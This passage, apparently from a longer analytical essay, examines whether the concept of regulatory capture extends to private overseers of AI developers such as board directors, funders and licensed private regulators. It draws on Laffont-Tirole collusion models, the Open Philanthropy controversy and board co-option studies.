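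These powers determine how much a director's capture can explain about a board's decision. Suppose a board of seven votes 5–2 to release a risky model, and the director appointed by the funder votes yes out of friendship with the executives. The developer may well have captured him, but the release would have gone ahead 4–3 even if he had voted no. If the other directors relied on his judgment about safety, however, he may have swayed several of them, in which case the developer needed to win over only him. Executives can also win over a majority of the board while the safety-minded director stays independent and loses every vote.

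The funder could also go easy on the developer even if no one on its staff has been swayed, if the director is its main source of information. Abbott and colleagues describe targets that capture a regulator through its intermediary, for example by getting the intermediary to recommend softer rules. To make the funder lenient, the developer may need to win over only the person who reports to it, whereas making the board lenient would take a majority. Abbott and colleagues think capture becomes much harder when the regulator and the intermediary monitor each other. A funder could monitor its director by also talking to the developer's other employees and critics.

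### Isn't a director supposed to side with the company?

A bank examiner works for the public and is not part of the bank, whereas a director is part of the company and owes it loyalty. Calling a director captured for siding with the company may therefore seem odd, since that is the director's job. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of company.

According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other groups only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests. A director can ask for more safety testing on the grounds that an accident would ruin the company, but she can't ask stockholders to accept permanently lower profits purely for the sake of outsiders. If she votes for a release that is legal and profitable but puts outsiders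 at risk, she has met her legal duty. A funder that expected her to vote against it misunderstood what a board seat could achieve.

The company and its chief executive are distinct. A director who lets the chief executive mislead the stockholders has failed the people she owes a duty to, and she can't defend herself by claiming loyalty to the company.

A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more benefits to people other than its stockholders. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefits named in the charter. A director of such a company may vote for a safety measure that costs the stockholders money.

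But the law doesn't say how much weight safety should get. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition rules out little more than absurd decisions. The director owes members of the public no duty based on their interest in the benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

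The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on these duties for the first time on July 29, 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private company needed money and turned to two existing investors, in a deal that would raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued the independent committee that had negotiated it. The court said that directors of a public benefit corporation can't simply seek the best price for stockholders when selling control, because they have to balance all three interests. But it dismissed the case because the stockholders had not challenged how the committee struck that balance. They had complained mostly about their own money, arguing that the committee had not properly checked what the market would offer.

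The ruling confirms that directors of a public benefit corporation have a different purpose, but also a lot of freedom in pursuing it. It leaves open how a court would treat a board that neglected its public benefit, since nobody in the case alleged that. A director who sided with profit over safety can say that the law permitted her choice, but not that the law required it. A critic who calls her captured will need evidence about why she chose as she did.

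The objection mostly fails for a nonprofit. The Massachusetts guide for charity directors says directors owe their duties to the charitable mission at least as much as to the organisation. A director who helps the executives expand the organisation in ways that harm the mission is failing in that duty. OpenAI was a nonprofit when Karnofsky joined its board, so he could not have claimed a duty to make money for shareholders.

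The mission may still give a director honest reasons to side with the executives. If the executives of a charity that exists to develop AI safely say it will fall behind without more money, a director may agree to a commercial deal because she thinks the mission depends on it. She may be wrong even though no one has captured her.

### Which benchmark to use

Carpenter and Moss judge capture against the public interest. Doole, Stephens and Bertram (2024), writing about environmental regulation in New Zealand, agree that nobody can conclusively diagnose capture without a clear idea of the public interest in the case at hand. They borrow the philosopher Brian Barry's definition of the public interest as the interests people have in common as members of the public, but they don't claim to have settled what it is. They think the definition is easier to apply to particular circumstances than in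 the abstract. They also warn that groups pursuing their own interests often present them as the public's.

A private overseer has at least three other possible benchmarks: the company's charter, the funder's aims and the shareholders' return. An invented case shows how much the choice matters.

Suppose a public benefit corporation has a new model ready to sell. Outside testers want six more weeks to check whether it could help criminals break into payroll systems. A director whom a foundation put on the board casts the deciding vote to release the model at once. The early release earns the stockholders an extra $200 million and gives customers $100 million of value beyond what they pay. But there is a 2 percent chance that the model has a flaw the testers would have caught, which would cause $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $400 million. The company would have to pay for only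 an eighth of it, so its expected bill is $50 million.

Judged by the shareholders' return, the director voted correctly, since the stockholders can expect to be $150 million better off.

If we measure the public interest by adding up everyone's gains and losses, the vote was a mistake, because the gains are $300 million and the expected damage is $400 million. But this conclusion depends heavily on the 2 percent chance of a flaw, which in real life would be somebody's guess. If the chance were below 1.5 percent, releasing the model early would have been the better choice.

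If the charter forbids the company from releasing a model before outside testers have finished, then by that standard the director broke a clear promise, regardless of the size of the risk.

The foundation might care only about disasters that could kill millions of people. Payroll fraud would then be outside its concerns, and judged by the foundation's aims, the director's conduct would be neither wrong nor especially good.

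The best starting benchmark is the task the overseer publicly accepted, whether in the charter, a nonprofit's mission or the published terms of an appointment. Because the task was public before the disputed decision, the critic can't invent a standard after the fact, and the overseer can't quietly replace the task with an easier one. The shareholders' return is the right benchmark only if the overseer's task was to protect shareholders. The funder's aims matter to the extent that the overseer agreed to pursue them.

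Judging an overseer only by the developer's charter has drawbacks. A charter may promise only to "benefit humanity", which almost any decision could be said to do. A developer may also write its charter to demand so little that an overseer could follow it faithfully and still leave the public at risk. The overseer should therefore also be judged by the public interest. An overseer that abandoned the task it accepted has failed whoever gave it that task, but a critic who compares this to the capture of a government regulator also has to argue that the public was worse off.

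A funder may not have sought oversight of a developer for the public's sake. Suppose a foundation takes a board seat because it wants the developer to fund its favourite kind of research, and its director gradually stops pressing for the research. The foundation has lost something it wanted, but the public may have lost nothing, and may even have gained if the research was poor. Even a funder that sincerely wants to protect the public may be wrong about how to do so.

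Still, the public can lose when a private overseer fails, even if the funder's aims were eccentric. Legislators may leave a developer alone because they believe a serious organisation is watching it from the inside. If that organisation has stopped watching, the public has less protection than the legislators think. This resembles Olney's hope that a nominal commission would satisfy the demand for government supervision of the railroads. To make this argument about a particular board seat, a critic would have to show that somebody did less because they relied on it.

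### When the funder is accused of doing the capturing

So far we have discussed capture by the developer, but others can capture a regulator too. Regulatory Frontlines' *Regulatory failure (5)* (2022) describes a school of thought in which a regulator can be captured by the companies it regulates, the people its regulation benefits, or the politicians above it.

Abbott and colleagues define capture very broadly, as one party dominating another in a way that restricts the other's freedom to do its regulatory work. An intermediary can therefore capture a regulator. Auditors, for example, may press for rules that create more work for auditors. A regulator can also capture its intermediary, which may benefit the public if it keeps a powerful target from capturing the intermediary. Under this definition, a funder has captured a director who does whatever the funder tells him, even if the result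 is stricter oversight of the developer.

One private regulator can capture another. Marques (2019), in *Private regulatory capture via harmonization*, used interviews and archives to study three bodies that global retailers and their trade associations had set up to harmonise the codes of conduct on factory labour that the retailers already had for their suppliers. Marques found that the new bodies drew on the retailers' market power and supplanted other private regulators. The retailers took over the regulation of supply chains mainly by replacing the existing regulators rather than by winning over their staff.

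Critics have cast Open Philanthropy, the funder in Ofer's story, as a special interest of this kind. Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Politico said Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The three senators leading the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a law to require licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

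The critics accused Open Philanthropy of steering Congress towards its own concern, that future AI could threaten human survival, and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. They also said this served the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that few companies could cope with a licensing system, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". Politico also described financial and personal ties between Open Philanthropy and both OpenAI and Anthropic.

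Open Philanthropy denied that it was motivated by money. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the 2017 grant to OpenAI was not an investment, and that many of the AI policy groups Open Philanthropy funded did not share its concern about catastrophe. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic but promised to put any returns into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden large companies and help start-ups, which would not be subject to them.

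Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. However, Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, stating that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also stated that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

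These replies work better against the second accusation than the first. If Open Philanthropy's backers didn't stand to make money, that weakens the claim that they were serving the AI companies, but people can push a government towards their own priorities without seeking profit. Doole and colleagues think campaigns for the public interest are unlikely to count as capture even when they succeed. That helps Open Philanthropy only if its priorities were in the public interest, which Raji disputed.

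Levine's argument about licensing depends on how a law is written. A start-up below the threshold would escape the burden, but one that hoped to build an equally powerful model would face the same requirements with less money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". It is hard to argue that the fellows were carrying out the industry's wishes when two of the companies most likely to benefit disagreed.

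Politico showed that Open Philanthropy had paid for access to people who were writing AI policy. It didn't identify any provision that a fellow had changed, and Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Several offices said the fellows worked under their supervision or that the senator made the decisions. This evidence is stronger than motive alone, because Open Philanthropy acted and its fellows were in a position to influence laws, but it doesn't show what they did there.

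Ofer's story and Politico's are compatible, although Open Philanthropy has opposite roles in them. In Ofer's, a developer tried to influence the director who was supposed to oversee it, while in Politico's, the funder tried to influence Congress. Proving one would do little to prove the other, because a different overseer allegedly yielded to influence in each.

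## Whether the standard meanings extend to a private overseer

Karnofsky's complaint about "a strained analogy" is fairest for Stigler's meaning of capture, in which an industry gets the state to use its power over other people.

An aviation regulator can forbid a new airline to fly, but even the whole board of an AI developer can't stop other companies from training large models. A funder can refuse a rival a grant, but the rival can look for money elsewhere. A developer that wins over its own directors or its funder therefore gains no protection from competitors, so entry-barrier capture of these overseers can't happen.

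A developer might still use a friendly funder to influence someone who does have that power, which is roughly what critics suspected of Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress. But if the critics were right, Congress was the captured regulator, and the funder was a means of capturing it.

Some private bodies can shut companies out of a market without legal backing. Suppose hospitals buy AI systems only from developers certified by a particular auditor, and the largest developer persuades that auditor to require a $50 million test. Smaller rivals that couldn't afford the test would lose the hospitals' business. The auditor has this power because the hospitals insist on its approval. A director of one developer doesn't have this power over its competitors, since their customers don't require that director's approval.

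### A duty to check and a way to weaken it

Corrosive capture doesn't require power over outsiders. The overseer needs a duty to check the company and some way of doing it less thoroughly.

Suppose a developer's board has a safety committee that must approve a security review before any new model goes on sale. The executives first ask the committee to accept a shorter review, then to accept a summary, and finally to exempt any model they describe as a minor update. The committee agrees each time because the executives have spent months lobbying its members. The duty to review came from a board resolution rather than a statute, but the developer has escaped it in much the same way as a bank escapes its legal duties when its examiner is lenient.

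Corrosive capture requires a duty to oversee the developer. A foundation that only donates has no checks to weaken, so its friendliness can't be corrosive capture. But if it had promised to examine the developer's safety work every year and then stopped, that could qualify.

Corrosive capture can happen on a board, but outsiders will find it harder to prove there than at a government agency. When an agency becomes lenient, researchers can often count the inspections it dropped or the fines it stopped issuing, but a director can become lenient by not asking a question in a private meeting.

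Carpenter and Moss's full definition is harder to apply to a board. It covers regulation "in law or application", and a board resolution isn't law, so anyone using the definition here has to drop that condition openly. The requirement that the industry intended the change and acted on it applies as written. But the definition also requires regulation to go wrong repeatedly, and a board makes far fewer decisions than an agency. A director might face only three serious safety decisions in her term, and two lenient votes out of three would be weak evidence of a pattern.

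Kwak's cultural capture works through group membership, status and social ties, which affect people wherever they work. A director may be more exposed to them than a bank examiner, since she meets the same executives for years as their colleague. However, a director is supposed to identify with the company, so if a shared identity were enough to prove capture, nearly every director would count as captured. A critic also has to show that the director stopped doing the task she accepted.

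The difference between strong and weak capture depends on how much the public loses, so it applies to any overseer. Suppose a safety-minded director's work is worth 10 to the public and costs 1. If the executives win her over completely, the public loses the benefit of 10 and still bears the cost of 1. This is technically strong capture, because the public would be better off without her, but the net harm is trivial. If legislators had also cancelled an inspection worth 30 because they trusted her to watch the company, the net harm would be 31. A single director usually costs so little that her capture can do serious net harm only if other people have relied on her.

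### A model that began with organisations in general

Dal Bó's definitions of capture both refer to the state. But the three-level economic model that *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) uses to explain how influence works inside government didn't start out as a theory of government.

It goes back to the economist Jean Tirole's work on organisations. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in a journal the next year, Tirole (January 1985) argued that coalitions within an organisation can make it much less efficient, because they can reduce both supervision and communication. In the model, a *principal* wants some work done, an *agent* does it, and the principal hires a *supervisor* to watch the agent. For example, the three could be a factory owner, a worker and a foreman. The foreman may learn that a job is easier than the worker claims, and the worker may give him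 something to keep quiet.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied this structure to regulation, with Congress as the principal, the regulatory agency as the supervisor, and the regulated firm as the agent. They state that their model builds on Tirole's 1986 article and on their own earlier work on regulated firms. Because the structure came from a theory of organisations, applying it to a company's board moves it back towards its original use.

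This history shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on public power, but it doesn't settle what to call it. The general name is *collusion*, a side deal in which an overseer hides what it knows in return for something from the party it oversees. Laffont and Tirole used the term "regulatory capture" when the overseer was a government agency.

#### How the firm profits from hiding information

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm is a monopoly, and Congress pays its costs and receives its revenue. Each unit costs β − e to make, where β is how costly the firm's technology is and e is how hard its managers work to cut costs. The technology can be efficient (low β) or inefficient (high β). Congress can see the final cost but can't tell how much of it is due to technology and how much to effort.

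An efficient firm can therefore pretend to be an inefficient one. Suppose β differs by Δβ between the two kinds of firm. If an inefficient firm has to make an effort of e to reach a certain cost, an efficient firm can reach the same cost with an effort of only e − Δβ. Congress pays it for the full effort, and it keeps the difference. If ψ(e) is the cost to the managers of making an effort e, the efficient firm's gain from concealment is

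R = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ).

The agency investigates the firm on behalf of Congress. It sometimes finds proof of how efficient the firm's technology is and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide proof but can't forge it. If it proves to Congress that the firm is efficient, Congress stops overpaying and the firm loses its gain, R. An efficient firm would therefore pay up to R to keep the agency quiet. An inefficient firm has no reason to offer a bribe because it gains nothing from concealment.

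Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm has to spend 1 + λ to give the agency a benefit worth 1, so each unit it spends is worth only k = 1/(1 + λ) to the agency. The agency gains less than the firm spends because both sides could end up in court over a cash bribe, an official would usually prefer the cash to an expensive dinner, and many officials dislike betraying the public.

#### The smallest reward that keeps the supervisor honest

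Let s₁ be the supervisor's income when it hands over proof that the firm is efficient, and s₀ its income when it says that it found nothing. Hiding the proof costs the supervisor s₁ − s₀. To make up for this, the firm has to spend (1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀). A bribe isn't worthwhile if that is at least as much as the firm would gain from it:

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ R.

Dividing both sides by 1 + λ gives

s₁ − s₀ ≥ kR.

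The reward for reporting must be at least k times what the agent gains from concealment.

Suppose a director of an AI developer finds a test result that would delay a profitable release, and concealing it is worth R = $100 million to the developer. Suppose also that k = 0.4, which means λ = 1.5 and the developer must spend $2.50 to give the director something worth $1 to her. The reward for reporting must then be at least 0.4 × $100 million, or $40 million.

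If the reward were only $30 million, the developer could spend $80 million on favours worth $32 million to the director. She would be $2 million better off than if she reported the result, and the developer would be $20 million ahead. If the reward were $45 million, the developer would have to spend $112.5 million to match it, which is more than the secret is worth. At $40 million, neither side can gain from a deal, and the model assumes that the director reports the result.

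No company pays a director anything like $40 million for reporting a bad test, but reducing k or R could also satisfy the condition. Banning gifts and jobs from the company would reduce k, as would choosing a director who would hate to take them. If k were 0.01, a reward of $1 million would be enough. Reducing R means giving the developer less to gain from the director's silence.

Laffont and Tirole concentrate on reducing R. An efficient firm gains more from pretending to be inefficient when Congress pushes inefficient firms to work hard, so Congress gives a firm that looks inefficient less incentive to cut its costs. This makes bribery less tempting but raises production costs and prices.

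When Congress sets up its payments in the best way, the agency always reports honestly and nobody pays a bribe. The public still bears the cost of preventing bribes, which is why Laffont and Tirole call attempts at capture only the "tip of the iceberg", a phrase they take from Tirole's article. So an overseer with a clean record may still have faced temptation. A board, for example, may have avoided scandals by adopting strict and expensive rules.

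#### Why a second pressure group may not help

A safety campaigner on a board might not cancel out a director who is close to the executives. Laffont and Tirole give a reason. They add to their model a group of local residents who suffer from the firm's pollution and want it to produce less. In the model, an inefficient firm produces less when Congress is unsure of its technology, so the residents would like the agency to hide proof that a firm is inefficient.

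To reduce this temptation, Congress narrows the gap between the firm's output when its technology is known and its output when it isn't. This gives a firm whose technology is unknown more incentive to cut costs, which also increases what an efficient firm gains from concealment. Laffont and Tirole call the residents and the firm "objective accomplices" because both benefit when Congress is badly informed. In the abstract of the published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), they conclude that a group has more power when it gains from inefficient rather than efficient regulation.

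This depends on the details of the example and does not hold for every pair of opposing groups. But a supervisor in this model can only choose whether to stay silent, so the groups that gain from silence have the most reason to influence it. On a board, those groups may include a developer's critics as well as its executives.

### Who pays when the beneficiary is humanity

In the model, Congress pays the agency's reward out of taxes. Laffont and Tirole estimate that each dollar raised this way costs the American public about 30 cents beyond the dollar itself. Congress also receives the agency's report and acts on it. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, which they admit is "clearly an oversimplification".

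Now suppose that an AI developer's charter says the company exists to benefit humanity. Divided among eight billion people, the $40 million reward would cost each of them half a cent, which would be well worth paying if the director's report prevented a serious accident. But humanity as a whole can't pay a director, sign a contract with her, read her report or order the developer to stop, and it is even harder to organise than Stigler's consumers, so somebody has to act on its behalf.

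The developer could pay the director. Companies already pay many of their directors, but the fee usually doesn't depend on whether they uncover anything. With a fixed fee, s₁ and s₀ are equal, so the reward for reporting is zero. In the model, even a small favour would then be enough to keep the director silent. Reporting bad news could even cost her future fees if the executives have a say in whether she keeps her seat.

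A foundation that put a director on the board could pay her for what she reports to it, as far as her duty of confidentiality allows. The foundation would bear the whole cost of the reward, though most of the benefits would go to strangers. It might still pay, since philanthropists do spend money on strangers. But the foundation is also supposed to act for humanity, and nobody rewards it for announcing that a developer it supported has become dangerous. Such an announcement may embarrass the foundation as much as the developer.

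A government could pay and act on the reports, as Congress does in the model. The overseer would then no longer be purely private.

That leaves the overseer's own conscience and reputation. Laffont and Tirole treat a concern for public service as one reason favours are worth less to an official than they cost the firm, so a conscientious director has a low k. A director who expects admiration for exposing a danger has a higher s₁. These motives can keep an overseer honest without payment, but outsiders can't measure them, and a new director may not share them. The choice of person may matter more for a private overseer than for an agency that a legislature can reward or punish.

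Directors who get no reward for reporting have not necessarily sold their silence. For that to happen, the developer has to make an offer, and each side has to trust the other to keep a secret bargain that no court would enforce. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a way around this problem. A firm may prefer to reward lenient regulators with well-paid jobs instead of bribes, because everyone can see the jobs and will believe that the firm keeps its promises. The paper treats regulators as one example of people who advise or decide for a third party, which also describes a director with a duty to outsiders. A developer known for rewarding its former overseers might therefore influence such a director without ever proposing a deal.

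Laffont and Tirole point out that if nobody in the system is benevolent, it may be better to limit the regulators' authority. On a board, this could mean writing a testing requirement into the charter so that neither the executives nor the directors can waive it alone. They would lose the freedom to make a sensible exception, but the developer would have less to gain from winning over a director.

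### Between a public agency and a board seat

Some proposed overseers would fall between government agencies and company directors. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI, an idea Hadfield and Clark first published in 2019. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a regulator could oversee.

In a regulatory market, the government decides what result it wants. It might set a limit on how many fraudulent transactions a bank's AI system may approve, or require self-driving cars to have a reasonably low accident rate. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that they can achieve the result. The government then requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and it audits the regulators to check that they are achieving the result.

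The regulators choose their own methods. One might write rules and punish companies that break them, while another might build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but they don't want industry to make value judgments that belong to elected governments. They expect competition to encourage regulators to invent better methods, and accept that the system won't suit every case.

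A licensed private regulator borrows some of the state's coercive power, because a company must have a regulator, even though it can choose which one. This makes entry-barrier capture possible, since large developers could persuade the licensed regulators to demand procedures that only large developers can afford. They would have to persuade every licensed regulator, though, or a newcomer could hire a cheaper one.

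Corrosive capture looks like the greater danger, because a regulator can attract customers by being lenient. Laffont and Tirole's condition can be adapted to show how large a penalty the government must threaten to prevent it. Suppose again that concealment is worth 100 to the developer and that k is 0.4. The developer also pays the regulator a fee of 20, and will move to a competitor if the regulator reports the problem. By staying silent, the regulator can gain up to 40 in favours and keep the fee, for a total of 60. To keep it honest, the government must threaten it with an expected loss of at least 60. If the penalty is losing its licence and audits catch one concealed problem in four, the licence must be worth at least 240 to the regulator. A small regulator with few other customers may not have that much to lose.

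Dean Ball's proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, involves less compulsion because developers could choose whether to join. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers as meeting a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from *tort liability*, meaning lawsuits for harm, when customers misused their models. Several bodies could compete, and Ball includes safeguards against their lowering standards to attract developers.

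A private certifier couldn't ban a newcomer, but a newcomer without a certificate would face lawsuits that certified rivals were protected from. Established developers could therefore use a captured certifier to raise a competitor's costs, which is a milder form of entry-barrier capture.

Legal protection large enough to attract developers also gives them more reason to influence the certifier, because it makes concealing problems more valuable. If a certificate saves a developer 60 in lawsuits, and exposure of a problem would mean losing the certificate, the developer's gain from concealment rises from 100 to 160. The reward needed to keep the certifier honest then rises from 40 to 64.

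California now has a voluntary system of its own. Governor Gavin Newsom approved a law on independent verification organisations on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the law takes effect on January 1 and places the framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. Verification organisations must have appropriate expertise, and they independently assess AI systems. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

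Independence is part of a verification organisation's job, so a developer that talked one into a generous assessment would have corrupted a state-approved check. That fits corrosive capture well. Entry-barrier capture fits less well, because no developer has to take part. It would become more plausible if insurers or large customers refused to deal with companies that hadn't been assessed.

Directors and funders resemble a public agency less than any of these bodies do, and a funder without shares resembles one least. The state doesn't license directors or funders as overseers or audit how well they check the developer, and they usually have power over only one company.

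### The danger of stretching the word

In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), the political scientist Giovanni Sartori gave a general reason to be wary of widening a term's meaning. Political scientists were applying terms they had developed for Western countries to the rest of the world, and they often made the terms fit by letting the meanings become vague. Sartori called this *conceptual stretching*.

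He separated the things a word applies to from the properties something must have for the word to apply. A word that covers more things usually requires fewer properties. "Vehicle" covers more things than "bicycle", but you learn less from hearing that someone owns a vehicle. Stretching occurs when people apply a word to more things without admitting that it has become less informative.

The term "regulatory capture" is easy to stretch to private overseers. When people hear that a regulator has been captured, they normally assume that a public body has legal power over an industry and is misusing it. Participants in the forum argument about OpenAI applied the term to one director of a nonprofit without first agreeing whether those assumptions still held. The television monologue that Ofer cited could show that companies try to influence officials, but a director has a different job, and hiring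 his relatives may not have the same effect.

Using "regulatory capture" too broadly can also make the term useless for telling cases apart. Directors usually know the executives, and many respect them. If that amounted to regulatory capture, the term would fit so many boards that readers would learn almost nothing from seeing it applied to OpenAI's. "Collusion" and "conflict of interest" already cover much of what critics want to say, and neither suggests that a government has failed.

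However, Sartori thought scholars could apply a concept more widely if they removed some of its required properties and said so. A critic can do that here by speaking of "capture of a private overseer" and explaining that the overseer has no public legal power. The critic should keep the other requirements: a duty to check the developer, a benchmark, a departure from that benchmark, and influence by the developer that helped cause the departure.

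The wider concept of capture is useful because it covers cases that "conflict of interest" and "collusion" miss. A conflict of interest may never affect anyone's judgment, and collusion requires a deal. An overseer can repeatedly go easy on a developer because of the developer's efforts without making a deal. People mean something close to this when they say a bank has captured its examiner, and it can happen on a board.

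Even if an author carefully defines "regulatory capture" further down, some people who see the term in a headline or forum comment will still think of a government agency. The longer phrase is clumsy, but it is less likely to be misread that way.

The table below shows whether each meaning extends to a private overseer. "Approved private body" covers Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators, the certifiers in Ball's proposal and California's verification organisations.

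| Meaning | What it requires | Approved private body | Board or director | Funder without shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-barrier capture | Power to keep out competitors | Possible if companies must use one; harder if joining is voluntary | No | No, though it may help a developer influence a government |
| Dal Bó's broad and narrow senses | Influence on the state or its agencies | Arguable, since the state approves the body | No, as worded | No, as worded |
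| Carpenter and Moss's definition | Law or its application, repeatedly turned from the public interest by the industry's intent and action | Yes, if its decisions count as applying the law | Only without the condition about law | Only without that condition, and only if it accepted a duty to check |
| Corrosive capture, without the condition about law | A duty to check that the overseer can weaken | Yes | Yes, if charged with oversight | Yes, if it accepted a duty to check |
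| Cultural capture | Shared identity, status or social ties that change how the overseer does its task | Yes | Yes, but a shared identity isn't enough | Yes, if it accepted a duty to check |
| Strong capture | A public that would be better off without the overseer or with a full replacement | Yes | Yes, but serious harm usually requires that others relied on the overseer | The same as for a director |
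| Collusion | Information the overseer can hide, and a side deal to hide it | Yes, and the government can punish it | Yes, and often nobody pays for honest reports | Yes, and often nobody pays for honest reports |

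## How private overseers lose independence, and what studies show

A developer can weaken an overseer without the secret bargain in Laffont and Tirole's model. It may help choose the overseer, pay her, offer her or her relatives jobs, control what she finds out, befriend her or threaten her. Most of these methods are lawful and common, and they leave different evidence in the records.

### The means of influence and their traces

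Executives who can influence the choice of directors may not need other ways to weaken the board's independence. An executive who expects hard questions about safety testing can suggest a director who has never given the subject much thought. The executive doesn't need to win her vote with favours, because she was unlikely to oppose the company on safety testing anyway. Company records show when a director joined the board and sometimes who proposed her, but they seldom show which other candidates the executives opposed.

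Pay gives a director a reason to keep her seat, and shares give her a reason to want the company to grow. Suppose she owns $2 million of the developer's stock and expects a delayed release to lower the share price by 10 percent. Voting for the delay would cost her $200,000, even though nobody has offered her anything. Owning shares makes her less independent if her task is to protect the public, though stockholders usually like directors to own them because it gives both the same interests. Pay and shares are the easiest means of influence to document, because contracts and share registers record them.

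A developer can also hire the overseer after she leaves her post, or hire her relatives while she still holds it. The hope of a job may affect her decisions years before any contract exists, even if she never gets one. A relative's job is visible sooner, and the developer can later take it away. Employment dates and disclosure forms show that the relative was hired, but not whether the relative would have got the job anyway.

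Executives largely decide which test results reach the board, when they arrive and in how much detail. A director who receives 400 pages the night before a vote has the information in a legal sense but can't do much with it. The dates on board papers and letters refusing requests for records can reveal this control, but outsiders may never see those documents.

Friendship and status make it harder to press someone, as Kwak argued in his account of cultural capture. Biographies show whether two people had the same employer or belonged to the same club, but not whether they like each other. Friendship can also help an overseer. *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), a post summarising research, suggests that directors' informal ties to executives below the chief executive can give the board a second source of information, because people who meet often and trust each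 other share more.

An executive can also threaten to drop a director at the next election, sue her over a leak or stop inviting a funder's staff to meetings. The executive doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, so the surviving evidence, such as a lawyer's letter or a resignation, comes mainly from threats that failed. Researchers have found the other means of influence much easier to study, although an auditor whose client can dismiss him is always under a kind of threat.

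### Boards that the chief executive helped to choose

*Board co-option* is a board's loss of independence because the executives it monitors influenced who sits on it. Outsiders can rarely observe that influence. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, therefore used a substitute that anyone can calculate from public records:

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ board size.

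On a board of nine with six such directors, co-option is 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67. Coles and colleagues studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies that excludes the smallest, from 1996 to 2010. Average co-option was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so this board would be more co-opted than average but not unusual.

Another version of the measure weights directors by their years of service, on the theory that long-serving directors have more influence. If the six newer directors have served two years each and the three longer-serving ones ten years each, the weighted score is 12 ÷ 42, or about 0.29. The sample average for this version was 0.31, so the same board now looks slightly less co-opted than average.

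Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares underperform the market. Coles and colleagues found that this link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average. The same increase in co-option was associated with about 7 percent more pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year. The chief executive's wealth was no more sensitive to the share price, so the extra pay doesn't look like compensation for taking more risk. Spending on buildings and equipment was about 3 percent higher, but that result disappeared when the researchers controlled for industry instead of the individual company.

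The dismissal result concerns how closely dismissals followed performance, not how often they happened. In the same calculations, when a company's shares merely matched the market, a more co-opted board was more likely to part with its chief executive. Companies often describe dismissals as voluntary, so the researchers counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced, which must have misclassified some departures.

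The share of legally independent directors explained little of these differences. On the average board, 69 percent of directors counted as independent, but nearly half of all directors had joined after the chief executive. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive were associated with weaker monitoring, while those already on the board were associated with stronger monitoring. So when a developer answers criticism by pointing to its independent directors, it also matters who recruited them.

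None of this proves that co-option causes lenient oversight, because a successful chief executive may stay for years, earn more and see most of the board retire without winning over any directors. Coles and colleagues controlled for time in office and for lasting differences between companies. They also used a 2002 rule change, when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added independent directors, which raised their co-option scores for a reason unrelated to their performance. The results broadly held.

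This test is useful but imperfect. The same rules reduced chief executives' influence over nominations, so the directors who raised the scores may have been less beholden to the chief executive than earlier recruits were. Other board and audit reforms were introduced at the same time, and the researchers had to separate their effects statistically.

The measure has become more widely used since then, according to Hasan and Miah's (2024) review, *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*. Some later results fit the original finding. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* reports that co-opted boards are less likely to adopt clawbacks, which let a company recover pay from its executives. The link is stronger when a co-opted director sits on the pay committee. Ghafoor, Yousaf and Li (2024), in *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings*, found that companies with more co-opted boards hold more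 cash, and they consider this behavior opportunistic.

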